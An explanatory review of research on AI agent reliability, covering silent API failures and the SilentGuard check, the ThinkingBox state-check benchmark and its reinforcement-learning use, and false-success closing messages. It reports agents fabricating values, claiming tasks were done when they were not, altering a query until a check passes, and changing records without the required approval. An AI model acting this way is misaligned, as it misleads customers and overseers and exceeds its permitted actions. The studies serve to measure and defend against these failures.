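Both designs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each handled 200 conversations per flowchart with a simulated customer. A Claude judge scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including task success, which meant following the procedure to an end point. A task success score of 3 or lower counted as a failure.

| Procedure | Steps in the flowchart | Failures with one prompt | Failures with LangGraph | Cost per conversation (one prompt / LangGraph) |
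|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% | $0.10 / $0.08 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% | $0.08 / $0.05 |
| Insurance claim | 55 | 5% | 17% | $0.22 / $0.17 |

The single prompt averaged higher than LangGraph on all five criteria for all three procedures, with averages of 4.53 to 5.00 against 4.17 to 4.84. Because a Claude judge might prefer text that Claude wrote freely, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the conversations again. The single prompt still scored significantly higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and LangGraph did so in none. The single prompt's advantage in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared.

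The failure rates depend more on the judge. For travel booking, GPT-4.1 gave the single prompt an average task success score of 4.89 and LangGraph 4.69. A failed conversation loses at least two points, so there can have been at most 11 failures in 200 conversations for the single prompt and 31 for LangGraph. The table's percentages correspond to 23 and 48 failures.

Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to LangGraph breaking up the model's reasoning and adding routing errors, but their printed examples are weak support for this. In the Zoom example, both designs told the customer to check the browser's microphone permission. One simulated customer found it switched off, which solved the problem, while the other said it was already on. In the travel example, LangGraph's customer gave a budget of €2,600 for a group of four and only later said that this was per person. They blame the orchestration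 for losing that detail, but in the printed conversation the customer had not yet given it.

The experiment also leaves much of the usual argument for workflows untested. The model chose the branches in both designs, so neither had the exact, coded branching that *LLM-as-Code* recommends. The conversations involved no tools or outside records either. In the insurance example that the judge gave full marks, the agent told the customer it had confirmed his details, although it had no customer database to check. Such a test cannot show which design would pay the right claim. Dennis and colleagues limit their conclusion to conversations that follow a known procedure with a leading model, and say orchestration may still help where an agent has to work with databases or files.

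Two studies of other tasks reached different results. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) translated old business programs into Python with the same models, prompts and tools, and changed only whether code or the model controlled the steps. Programs translated under code control passed slightly more of the individual tests (96.1% to 96.9%, compared with 95.8% to 96.4%), and code control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. Model control more often produced a program that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Lwin and Kumar emphasise that code control did better in the worst runs, but its lead there was at most one point.

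In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 488 problems from 11 real-world procedures. The agents' success rate was 28 percentage points lower when they received a procedure as text than when they worked through a version compiled into explicit steps. The compiled version also gave far more consistent results between repeated runs. In the paper's motivating example, an agent must choose a care programme for a patient. The rule calls for complex care if the patient has a high risk score *or* a recent acute episode, but the agent may read "or" as "and", or follow the doctor's suggestion instead of the medical evidence.

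This conflicts with the LangGraph result less than it appears to. Xu and colleagues warn that splitting a text into steps may not help on its own, because a step can still contain a complicated rule and many irrelevant documents. Their compiler also divides difficult decisions into smaller ones, makes each step declare which intermediate results it reads and writes, and sets conditions that a result must meet before the next step can use it. For Wu's nightly job, such a condition could have required every signal to include the name of its source note, which would have excluded the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

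## Tools that return a wrong value without an error

A program can recognise an error message in its data by the wording, but it has no such clue when a tool returns a wrong number that looks ordinary.

Agents get much of their information through APIs, which let one program request data from another. In a *silent API failure*, the reply is well formed and carries a success code, but its content does not answer the request. Suppose the shop's agent requests the number of March orders that customers returned. It follows the documentation and uses a filter called "state", but the filter's actual name is "status". The order system ignores the unknown filter and counts every March order, so the agent receives 400 instead of 30.

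Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi of the biotechnology company Genentech measured such failures in real services and built SilentGuard to protect agents against them (*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*).

### Faults in 15 public services

The researchers sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research services. Eleven returned a success code and no warning for at least one kind of mistake.

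| Mistake in the request | Silent response | Services | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter name | Ignores the filter | 10 of 15 | ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225 |
| Typo or wrong format in a filter's value | Ignores the filter | 3 of 14 | iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings, ignored a date written day first and counted all dates |
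| More records per page than the service allows | Returns a shorter page | 6 of 14 | GitHub's search sent fewer records than the request asked for |

Incomplete results do harm when the agent treats them as complete. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". The paper reports 91 confirmed silent failures in 15 biology tools, including 52 in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects an API to the agent. Both studies looked for likely mistakes, so they show how many services can fail this way but not how often ordinary requests do.

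Whether a mistake raises an error depends largely on how the service publishes its rules. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 219 altered requests on commercial services from 27 vendors. Excluding requests the services interpreted correctly, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. For example, one people-search service expected a company size as "51,200". When given "51-200", it returned 160,884 people instead of 28,417, the same number as with no size filter. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the intermediary they used to reach the vendors, and Monid's validator produced almost all the errors. That fits their explanation, since a validator can enforce only machine-readable rules. When they added one filter's permitted values to its schema, failures fell from 88 of 88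 attempts to 0 of 89.

### Why agents pass the value on

Agents are much more honest about a failure when the tool's reply marks it as an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on tool replies that contained no usable value. When the status was "error", the model never made up a value or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" and the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]", the model made up one or the other in 45.3% of 86 cases. Requiring it to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer cut the rate of these fabrications across all 688 cases from 14.10% to 0.87%.

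That instruction works because the model can detect that the reply is unusable. An incomplete reply that looks normal is harder to catch. In fault tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs when tools returned only part of the data, and in 40% when the prompt also told them never to fabricate. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them correctly without making up any data, and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

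Agents may also accept a tool's wrong answer when they could have answered correctly without it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted plausible wrong answers in web search results. The 14 models tested adopted these answers 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Some models' reasoning included doubts about the search result, or even the correct answer, but they still gave the user the wrong one.

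### Testing agents on a faulty catalogue

To measure the effect of wrong counts, Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 invented records. In each of 36 tasks, an agent had to find how many records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only the count, so the agent could not check the answer by reading the records. The researchers planted six faults, one at a time, such as dropping the last filter or replacing "and" with "or". Each fault persisted however often the agent queried the catalogue.

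Seven open-weight models, whose parameters developers can download, attempted every task twice under each fault, for a planned 432 faulty runs per model for each method. The percentages below are averages of the seven models' rates. With no protection, the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. This average includes a fault in which the catalogue ignored the word "not", which led to wrong answers in only 6.2% of runs, compared with about 88% for the other five faults.

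Adding an LLM judge barely helped. The agents still gave wrong answers in 71.7% of runs when the judge's verdict was only advisory, and in 70.8% when the harness blocked the replies it rejected. The judge received the task, the filters and the reply, but like a judge reading a finished run, it had no evidence that the number was wrong.

### A check that does not need the right answer

SilentGuard obtains that evidence by asking further questions. It relies on an *invariant*, a relation that any correct reply must satisfy, whatever the right value is. Every March order has either come back or not, so the two groups must add up to all March orders. If *N* is the count that the service returns, then:

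*N*(March and returned) + *N*(March and not returned) = *N*(March)

| Query | Working system | System that ignores the "returned" filter |
|---|---|---|
| March and returned | 30 | 400 |
| March and not returned | 370 | 400 |
| March | 400 | 400 |
| Do the first two add up to the third? | Yes: 30 + 370 = 400 | No: 400 + 400 = 800 |

The harness has to repeat the test for each condition. Suppose the shop has 5,000 orders in total and the harness tests only the condition "March". The faulty system gives 400 returned orders in March, 4,600 in other months and 5,000 altogether. The figures add up even though all three are wrong.

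SilentGuard applies the check as follows:

1. The agent requests a count.
2. For each condition, the harness requests the count with that condition reversed and the count with it removed. Three conditions therefore require six extra queries.
3. If every sum is correct, the harness passes the count to the agent.
4. If a sum is wrong, the harness sends the original request again and checks the new reply.
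5. If that fails too, the harness removes the count and tells the agent to try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined.
6. If the agent still answers with an unchecked count, the harness rejects the answer up to twice, then itself answers that the count cannot be determined. A checked count from a query with fewer conditions does not qualify.

*Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes a related method for finding bugs in database software. The method divides records into those for which a condition is true, those for which it is false, and those with no value. SilentGuard uses only the first two groups. If ten March orders had no return status, a working system would give 30 + 360, which is ten short of the total, and SilentGuard would wrongly reject the correct count of 30.

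When a request asks for a filtered list, the harness can check that each record meets the filter. It can also reject any filter name that is not among those the service publishes. Where no exact rule is available, SilentGuard learns patterns from correct replies, for example that prices are positive. These patterns can be wrong, so SilentGuard only warns the agent when a reply breaks one.

SilentGuard takes this approach from *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026). The warnings in that paper raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% on ToolMaze, a test of multi-step tasks with planted faults. In the catalogue experiment, however, the learned rules flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs, because a wrong count is still an ordinary number.

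### Warning the agent or withholding the number

Once the harness has evidence of a fault, the result depends on what it does with it.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers in faulty runs | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withhold the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

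The agents sometimes noticed a warning and still gave the wrong answer. With an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the LLM judge could see the results of the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those. When the harness blocked the counts that this better-informed judge rejected, wrong answers fell to 6.1%.

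Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number unless the prompt allows them not to. The fall in wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2% supports this, although one model still gave wrong answers in 59% of runs. Permission alone was not enough, because agents still gave wrong answers 73.3% of the time when the prompt urged caution and allowed "cannot be determined" but came with no check.

Hiding the failed count from the agent also matters. In a variant that accepted only counts that passed the check but still showed agents the failed one, 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often kept changing the query until a different count passed, then reported that count.

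Without protection, three stronger OpenAI models, all from before the GPT-6 generation, reported wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs. SilentGuard reduced this to between 0.0% and 1.4%. A warning was nearly enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which then gave 11.3% wrong answers, but not for the other two. When told to run the check themselves, the three models gave few wrong answers but stopped answering most questions, and their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

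### The price of abstaining

When the catalogue was faulty, the agent with SilentGuard gave no count in 95.8% of runs. Correct answers fell from 16.4% without SilentGuard to 2.4% with it, partly because the fault that makes the catalogue ignore "not" also disrupts SilentGuard's own queries and can make it reject a correct count. On tasks without a fault, accuracy was 84.9% with or without SilentGuard.

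The researchers combined these results to estimate performance when a fault affects a quarter of tasks. SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. An unprotected agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would give about 20 wrong answers and 645 correct ones, compared with about 220 wrong and 680 correct from the unprotected agent. SilentGuard would leave about 230 more tasks unanswered, but the unprotected agent would have answered most of those incorrectly.

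Repairing the count automatically looked more attractive than withholding it until the repair was tested on new faults, where it returned many wrong counts. On the original six faults, a variant that recalculated the count by another route gave 57.3% correct and 3.0% wrong answers. The researchers then wrote six new faults and ran the harness without a model on 216 cases. The repair variant returned 79 correct and 102 wrong counts, and 49 of its repairs were wrong but marked as verified. SilentGuard returned 41 correct and 53 wrong counts and withheld the other 122.

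An agent can recover if the service works and only the request is wrong. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine of the real services. Without protection, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct. Checking filter names against the published list worked just as well on its own, so the improvement did not come from the count invariant. When a query was rejected, the agent learned what to fix and rewrote it.

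Repeating a request helps only if the fault is temporary. Sending every request twice left 74.4% of answers wrong in the catalogue experiment. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, sending requests twice completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard, but it also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) found that data-analysis agents sometimes made a fresh check and still adopted the wrong answer, especially when the tool had corrupted the check too.

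### Wrong answers that satisfy the invariant

Checking that counts add up misses some faults. If a service treats a filter as the beginning of a word, a search for "return" also finds "returned", but the matching and non-matching records still add up to the total. When a service was built to falsify its counts consistently, the full check caught only 2.8% of its wrong answers. Detecting the rest would take an independent source of data.

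The agent may also send the wrong request. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars through a service whose documentation listed only the values "used" and "new". The service also accepted a value for certified cars, but the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. The service returned correct results for that request, so no invariant on its replies could reveal that the user had wanted certified cars.

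## Agents that change the wrong records and finish normally

A traveller asks a hotel chain's support agent to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room. The chain's policy requires a manager to approve this change first. In a Microsoft test, an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B handled the request 20 times and went ahead without approval in 15 of them. It changed the room, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller the job was done.

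The booking system correctly processed valid requests, and the agent's message to the traveller was true. But the rule about approval was in the policy manual, and the tool that changes bookings did not enforce it.

The case comes from *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a November 2026 Microsoft post about ThinkingBox, which tests agents on simulated office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works and reports results for 18 models on 507 tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

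### How the state check works

The tasks take place at five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. For the hotel tasks, the agent has 28 tools that read records, 10 that change them, and a policy manual of about 3,700 words. These tasks take nearly nine actions on average.

Each attempt runs as follows:

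1. The harness loads a known set of starting records.
2. It starts fresh copies of the tools for this attempt alone, so that nothing an earlier attempt changed can affect the result.
3. The agent talks to a simulated user, played by the model GPT-5.4-mini. The user has some facts that the opening request leaves out, such as a booking reference, and gives them only when the agent asks.
4. When the conversation ends, the harness collects the records through a route that the agent cannot use.
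5. The harness compares the whole database with the end state that the task requires. It first compares a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and then lists the fields that differ.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses a request for a quiet room as an example. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must record the preference on the booking and mark the ticket solved with the right resolution code. It may read the ticket first, skip the customer's profile or retry a failed lookup, because the check ignores the order of the calls. The check covers the whole database, so it also catches a duplicate ticket or a change to another guest's booking.

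Some required actions leave no record. For example, the quiet-room agent must also tell the guest that the hotel cannot guarantee the preference. The agent can phrase this in many ways, so an LLM judge answers one yes-or-no question about the reply. Only 30 of the 507 tasks include such a question.

The comparison is fair only if each task has one right answer, so the researchers revised or removed tasks whose policies supported conflicting outcomes. This excludes tasks with several defensible resolutions, like the airline booking where Opus 4.5 found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer.

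### What the failed runs looked like

Li and colleagues analysed 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed the check. They then counted how many of the failures would have passed a weaker test:

| What the weaker test requires | Share of failed runs that pass it |
|---|---|
| A closing message that signals completion and asks no question | 84.86% |
| The same, plus at least one call to a tool that changes records | 80.88% |
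| The same, plus no explicit error in the last tool reply | 67.24% |

So about two-thirds of the failures looked like finished jobs by all three signals.

A company that runs an agent would also want to know how many of the runs that look finished are wrong. Across the 12 models, the share was at least 56%. The last row of the table represents 53,697 failed runs that looked finished, and 41,827 runs passed the check. The 56% assumes that every passing run looked finished, and the share would be higher if some didn't. It should be lower for the best models, since the 12 models together failed about two-thirds of their runs and Claude Opus 5 fails about a third. If two-thirds of Claude Opus 5's failures look finished, about a quarter of its finished-looking runs are wrong.

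In 98.95% of all failed runs, including those that did not look finished, the records differed from the required end state. A field had the wrong value in 77.61% of all failed runs, the agent had made a change nobody requested in 43.30%, and a required change was missing in 25.36%. These categories overlap. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong order has made an unrequested change and left out a required one.

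These figures count departures from the required records, and not all departures are harmful. In one failed run, a customer asked about a parcel that had not arrived. The agent found her ticket and correctly told her it was still open. The policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, but it did not.

In a more serious failure, a car-insurance customer asked for an extension on a $210 payment that was seven days late. The insurer allowed customers in her tier two such arrangements in 12 months. The agent looked up her history, found two, and recorded "2 prior arrangements in 12 months" in a support ticket, but then granted a third. The billing tool moved the due date and returned no error. The agent closed the ticket and correctly told her that her account now showed three arrangements. Only the agent had access to both the policy manual, which contained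 the limit, and the billing system, which contained the count.

A programmer could put that limit into the billing tool, which already holds the count. The hotel's tool would need a way to find out whether a manager had approved the change.

### Why most failures have the label "tool usage"

Li and colleagues also gave each failed run one label for its main visible problem. A fixed set of rules assigned the labels, in this order:

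| Order | Label | When it applies | Average share across 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool usage | A tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent does not recover | 79.9% |
| 2 | No state-changing action | The agent never attempts a required change | 2.9% |
| 3 | Incomplete user resolution | The final reply is incomplete, contradictory or premature | 7.0% |
| 4 | Wrong state update | The agent changed records, and they do not match the required ones | 10.3% |

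The 10.3% figure seems to contradict the finding that most failures looked finished and left wrong records. The order of the rules explains much of the difference, because the figure covers only the failures left over after the first three rules. A run with one of the other labels may also contain a wrong change. For example, if an agent cannot find a customer, guesses the account and refunds the wrong person, the run gets the first label, although the harm came from the refund.

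The two measures also cover different parts of the run. For a run to look finished, only its last tool reply has to be free of errors, while an unrecovered error at any point can get a run labeled "tool usage". An agent whose third call fails and whose tenth succeeds can meet both conditions. Since 67% and 80% add up to 147%, close to half of the failed runs probably met both. This estimate is rough because the 67% pools the runs of 12 models and the 80% is an average across 14.

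An alarm on every tool error would catch many of these failures but also interrupt many good runs. GPT-5.4 averaged about two tool errors per run and still passed 65% of its runs. In one run that passed, a customer wanted to join the shop's membership scheme. The agent looked up her current membership, and the tool returned an error because she had none. That was useful information, and the agent then signed her up. A good detector would have to recognise whether the agent had recovered from an error, which is much harder than noticing the error.

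The mix of labels also varies by type of work, with "wrong state update" accounting for 29.9% of failures in car insurance but 3.5% in travel. Li and colleagues describe the labels as reproducible observations rather than causes. Microsoft nevertheless uses them to recommend sorting errors so that the agent retries only the recoverable ones, giving the agent no more tools than the job needs, and requiring human approval for changes that are hard to reverse. It has not measured how much each recommendation helps. Requiring approval would have stopped the hotel refund, provided the software enforced the rule instead of relying on the agent to remember it.

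### Success on average and success every time

*Pass@1* is the share of single attempts that pass, here out of 10,140 (507 tasks with 20 attempts each). *Pass^20* is the share of tasks that a model passes in all 20 attempts. The two measures rank the models differently:

| Model | Pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts (pass^20) | Tasks passed in some attempts | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
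| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.16% | 241 (47.5%) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 |

These are the latest published scores, but they leave out several of today's strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after Microsoft's post, and the evaluation doesn't include any earlier Claude Fable model or any Google model.

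GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average pass rate. Over 20 attempts at each task, Astra passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time, while Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and failed 31 every time. Astra therefore got the same result every time on three-quarters of the tasks, compared with a fifth for Kimi-K3. If an employee reviews every result and can ask for another attempt, Kimi-K3 will eventually complete more of the tasks correctly. Astra is the better choice for work that nobody reviews, although it may fail some kinds of request every time.

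The pass^20 column uses the observed counts. For most models, the paper reports a higher estimate, such as 30.62% instead of 25.2% for GPT-5.4. It calculates this estimate by raising each task's pass rate to the 20th power and averaging the results. A task that a model passed 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.95^20, or about 36% of a task, in the estimate but as zero in the observed count.

Passing a task 20 times in a row is limited evidence that a model is reliable. A model with an 86% chance of passing each attempt would still do so about 5% of the time.

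The scores depend partly on the test's settings. The models that Li and colleagues reached through Microsoft's Azure generally ran at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, so higher settings might change the ranking. The simulated user could also have caused some failures by inventing facts. Two LLM judges examined 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.33% as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged replies and confirmed only about half. Fewer than one in ten of the conversations examined contained a flagged reply, too few to explain most of the failures.

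Skill at short programming tasks is a poor predictor of these results. Eight of the models scored between 90.7% and 95.2% on HumanEval+, a set of 164 such tasks, but between 19.3% and 66.5% on ThinkingBox.

### Why failures cluster by task

The spread between tasks matters more than the average suggests. Suppose GPT-5.4 had the same 65.36% chance of passing every task, and each attempt were independent of the others. The chance of passing one task 20 times in a row would be:

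0.6536^20 ≈ 0.0002

Across 507 tasks, that predicts about 0.1 tasks passed every time, but GPT-5.4 did this on 128. The same assumptions predict almost no tasks that fail 20 times in a row, but there were 45.

It is reasonable to assume that the attempts are independent, because each one starts with fresh records and a new conversation. The assumption that every task has the same chance of success must therefore be wrong. The agent is nearly certain to succeed at some tasks and nearly certain to fail at others, so successes and failures cluster by task. The calculation for a twenty-step run was wrong in a similar way when every step depended on one server.

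One likely reason for the clustering is that each attempt gives the model the same request and the same policy. If the model tends to overlook a rule in that situation, it is likely to overlook it again in a new conversation. If the hotel chain received 100 requests like the traveller's and the rate of 15 in 20 held, the agent would change about 75 bookings without approval, and each change would look routine in the log.

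A company could also use this clustering by testing an agent repeatedly on typical requests, letting it handle the kinds it always gets right, and sending the rest to employees. But the benchmark counts results for exact tasks. A new request may resemble one the agent handles reliably and still involve a rule that it overlooks.

### Retries and votes

Kimi-K3 passed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, but a company could not get the same result simply by retrying. The benchmark identifies the successful attempt by checking for the required end state. A company would not have that end state, so it would not know which attempt to keep. It also could not safely run the agent again on the live database, since the first attempt might already have sent the refund.

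A company could instead have the agent propose a change several times without making it, and carry out the version that most attempts agree on. This works if the mistakes are rare or differ from each other. It makes things worse if most attempts make the *same* mistake. Suppose each attempt has a 75% chance of proposing the same wrong change, as in the hotel case. The chance that at least three of five attempts propose it is:

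10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five wrong proposals. A single attempt would make the wrong change 75% of the time. A majority vote among five attempts raises this to about 90%, and a vote among nine would raise it to about 95%.

Requiring all five attempts to agree would be safer. All five would propose the wrong change 24% of the time, and in nearly all the other cases they would disagree and the program could send the case to a manager. This takes five times as many runs, and it protects least against a model that makes the same mistake every time. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks in all 20 attempts. The published counts do not show whether it made the same error each time, but where it did, the attempts would agree and the program would carry out the wrong change.

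### Training on the state check

A state check returns pass or fail, so developers can also use it as a reward in *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way, on tasks that were not among the 507.

The researchers used GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, here in groups of eight. If five pass (reward 1) and three fail (reward 0), the average reward is 0.625. Each passing attempt is then 0.375 above the average and each failed one 0.625 below it, so training favours what the passing attempts did. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, even though the researchers have run eight full conversations.

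Many tasks produce the same result every time, so the researchers selected the training tasks by difficulty. They first had GPT-5.4 attempt each candidate to check that it was solvable. The untrained Qwen model then tried each one several times. From *k* successes in *n* tries, the researchers estimated how likely each possible success rate was, using a Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½) distribution. They sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty according to where most of the probability lay. After three successes in eight tries, for example, 54% of the probability lies between 8% and 40%, so the task counts as difficult. They kept the three middle bands, which cover success rates from 8% to 90%, leaving 187 tasks.

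After 50 training steps, they ran the model on the full benchmark again:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed in some attempts | 415 | 339 |
| Tasks never passed | 54 | 61 |
| Estimated cost per successful attempt | $0.177 | $0.139 |
| Estimated cost per task passed in all 20 attempts | $24.36 | $8.00 |

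The second-to-last row is the cost of all 10,140 attempts divided by the number of successful attempts, and the last row is that same cost divided by the number of tasks passed every time. Neither includes the cost of training.

In the hotel case, the trained model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts and passed the full check in 19. In the remaining attempt, the records lacked an expected tag. That is a far smaller mistake than an unauthorised refund, but the check scores both as zero.

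The training mainly made the model more consistent. The number of tasks it passed on every attempt nearly tripled, but the number it passed at least once fell by seven. Microsoft says this pattern is consistent with "sharpening", in which a model becomes more likely to use approaches that already work for it and loses some that it rarely tried. That would fit the training method, which left out tasks that the untrained model almost never solved. Two other Qwen models also improved in smaller training runs with the same kind of reward. Qwen3.6-27B rose from 32.94% to 53.17% on pass@1, and Qwen3.5-9B from 5.65% to 13.33%.

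It is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other work. Microsoft says the training tasks used different tools, data, business domains and policies from the benchmark, which it considers "out-of-distribution", meaning different in kind from what the model had trained on. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a write-up by a Korean developer community, points out that the project's documentation described transfer to unseen tasks in the *same* workflow domains and disclaimed out-of-distribution transfer. The 187 training tasks were not public, so outsiders could not inspect them to settle the matter. Microsoft acknowledges that the training and benchmark tasks share a style, a grading method and a design for the simulated user, and that it has not measured transfer to unrelated settings.

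Microsoft also warns that a reward built from such checks rewards exactly what the checks require "and nothing they leave out". For 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, the check does not cover the agent's final message. An agent can therefore make the right change, misreport it to the customer and still pass. It can also pass after using a forbidden method to reach the right records, if that method leaves no trace in the database. If the same kind of check were used as a training reward, both runs would receive the full reward.

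## Agents that report work they did not do

In a *false success*, an agent claims that a task is complete when the records show it is not. Most ThinkingBox checks don't cover the agent's closing message, but it is often the only part of a run that a customer or employee reads. A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" has no reason to write again until they notice the money hasn't arrived.

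About two-thirds of the failed ThinkingBox runs looked finished, but that figure doesn't measure whether their closing messages were true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the paper that described the airline agent and its missing $686 refund, examines closing messages. Its author, Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado, analysed 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, and 1,879 runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping.

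### Labelling false success and honest failure

Tau2-bench applies a state check after each conversation. The runs came from eight models, and 8,146 passed while 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two lists of phrases:

| Phrases in the closing message | Label | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set" | False success | 616 (35.6%) |
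| Only phrases that admit failure, hand over or ask to continue, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" | Honest failure | 753 (43.5%) |
| Both kinds or neither | Ambiguous | 361 (20.9%) |

Human labels for 200 of the runs in the first two groups agreed with the automatic ones in 91.5% of cases.

A run is automatically labelled a false success if the agent uses a confident phrase and the state check fails, even if the agent's statement is true. For example, the shop agent that refunded the jacket truthfully wrote "I have refunded $60 to your card", but its run would count as a false success because "refunded $60" matches the list of completion phrases and the records are wrong. The 616 cases may therefore include some accurate reports of wrong actions, though these also leave the customer believing that the problem is solved.

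### How common false success is

| Type of service | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The paper's text gives 48% for retail, but its counts imply 47%.

Telecom is the only one of the three domains in which the simulated customer can check the state of the system without relying on the agent. A customer who can see that the phone still has no connection may object before the agent closes the conversation. This is a plausible reason for the low figure, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis. There is only one telecom domain, with 15 false successes, and it also differs from the others in other ways. Its tasks include fixing devices, while the airline and retail tasks are about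 bookings, orders and refunds. Agents also failed only 11% of the telecom runs, compared with 22% of the other runs. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the system.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, it tended to argue there that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

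When an agent finishes a task on AppWorld, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program tests whether the apps contain the right data. A false report of success can therefore be identified without interpreting the agent's wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analysed, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

That figure is not directly comparable with the 45% for airlines. AppWorld has no ambiguous group, and without the ambiguous runs the airline and retail figures would rise to about 54% and 63%. Advani also excluded runs that ended without a status, and excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". The models are old too, with GPT-4o among the newest. Surprisingly, within this subset, false claims made up a larger share of failures on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). On the easiest tasks, agents that claimed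 success averaged 23 calls to the apps, while those that admitted failure averaged 37.

### Why simple word counts beat the judges

A detector scores each run by how suspicious it looks. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose a detector scores two false successes at 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine successes at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false success with a genuine one. The false success at 0.9 outscores all three genuine successes, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.83.

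Advani tried five LLM judges with several prompts and compared them with classifiers based on word frequency. These classifiers count the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each run, give more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to appear in false successes.

| Detector on tau2-bench | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best judge, with the whole trace | 0.58 |
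| Best judge, without the closing message | 0.64 |
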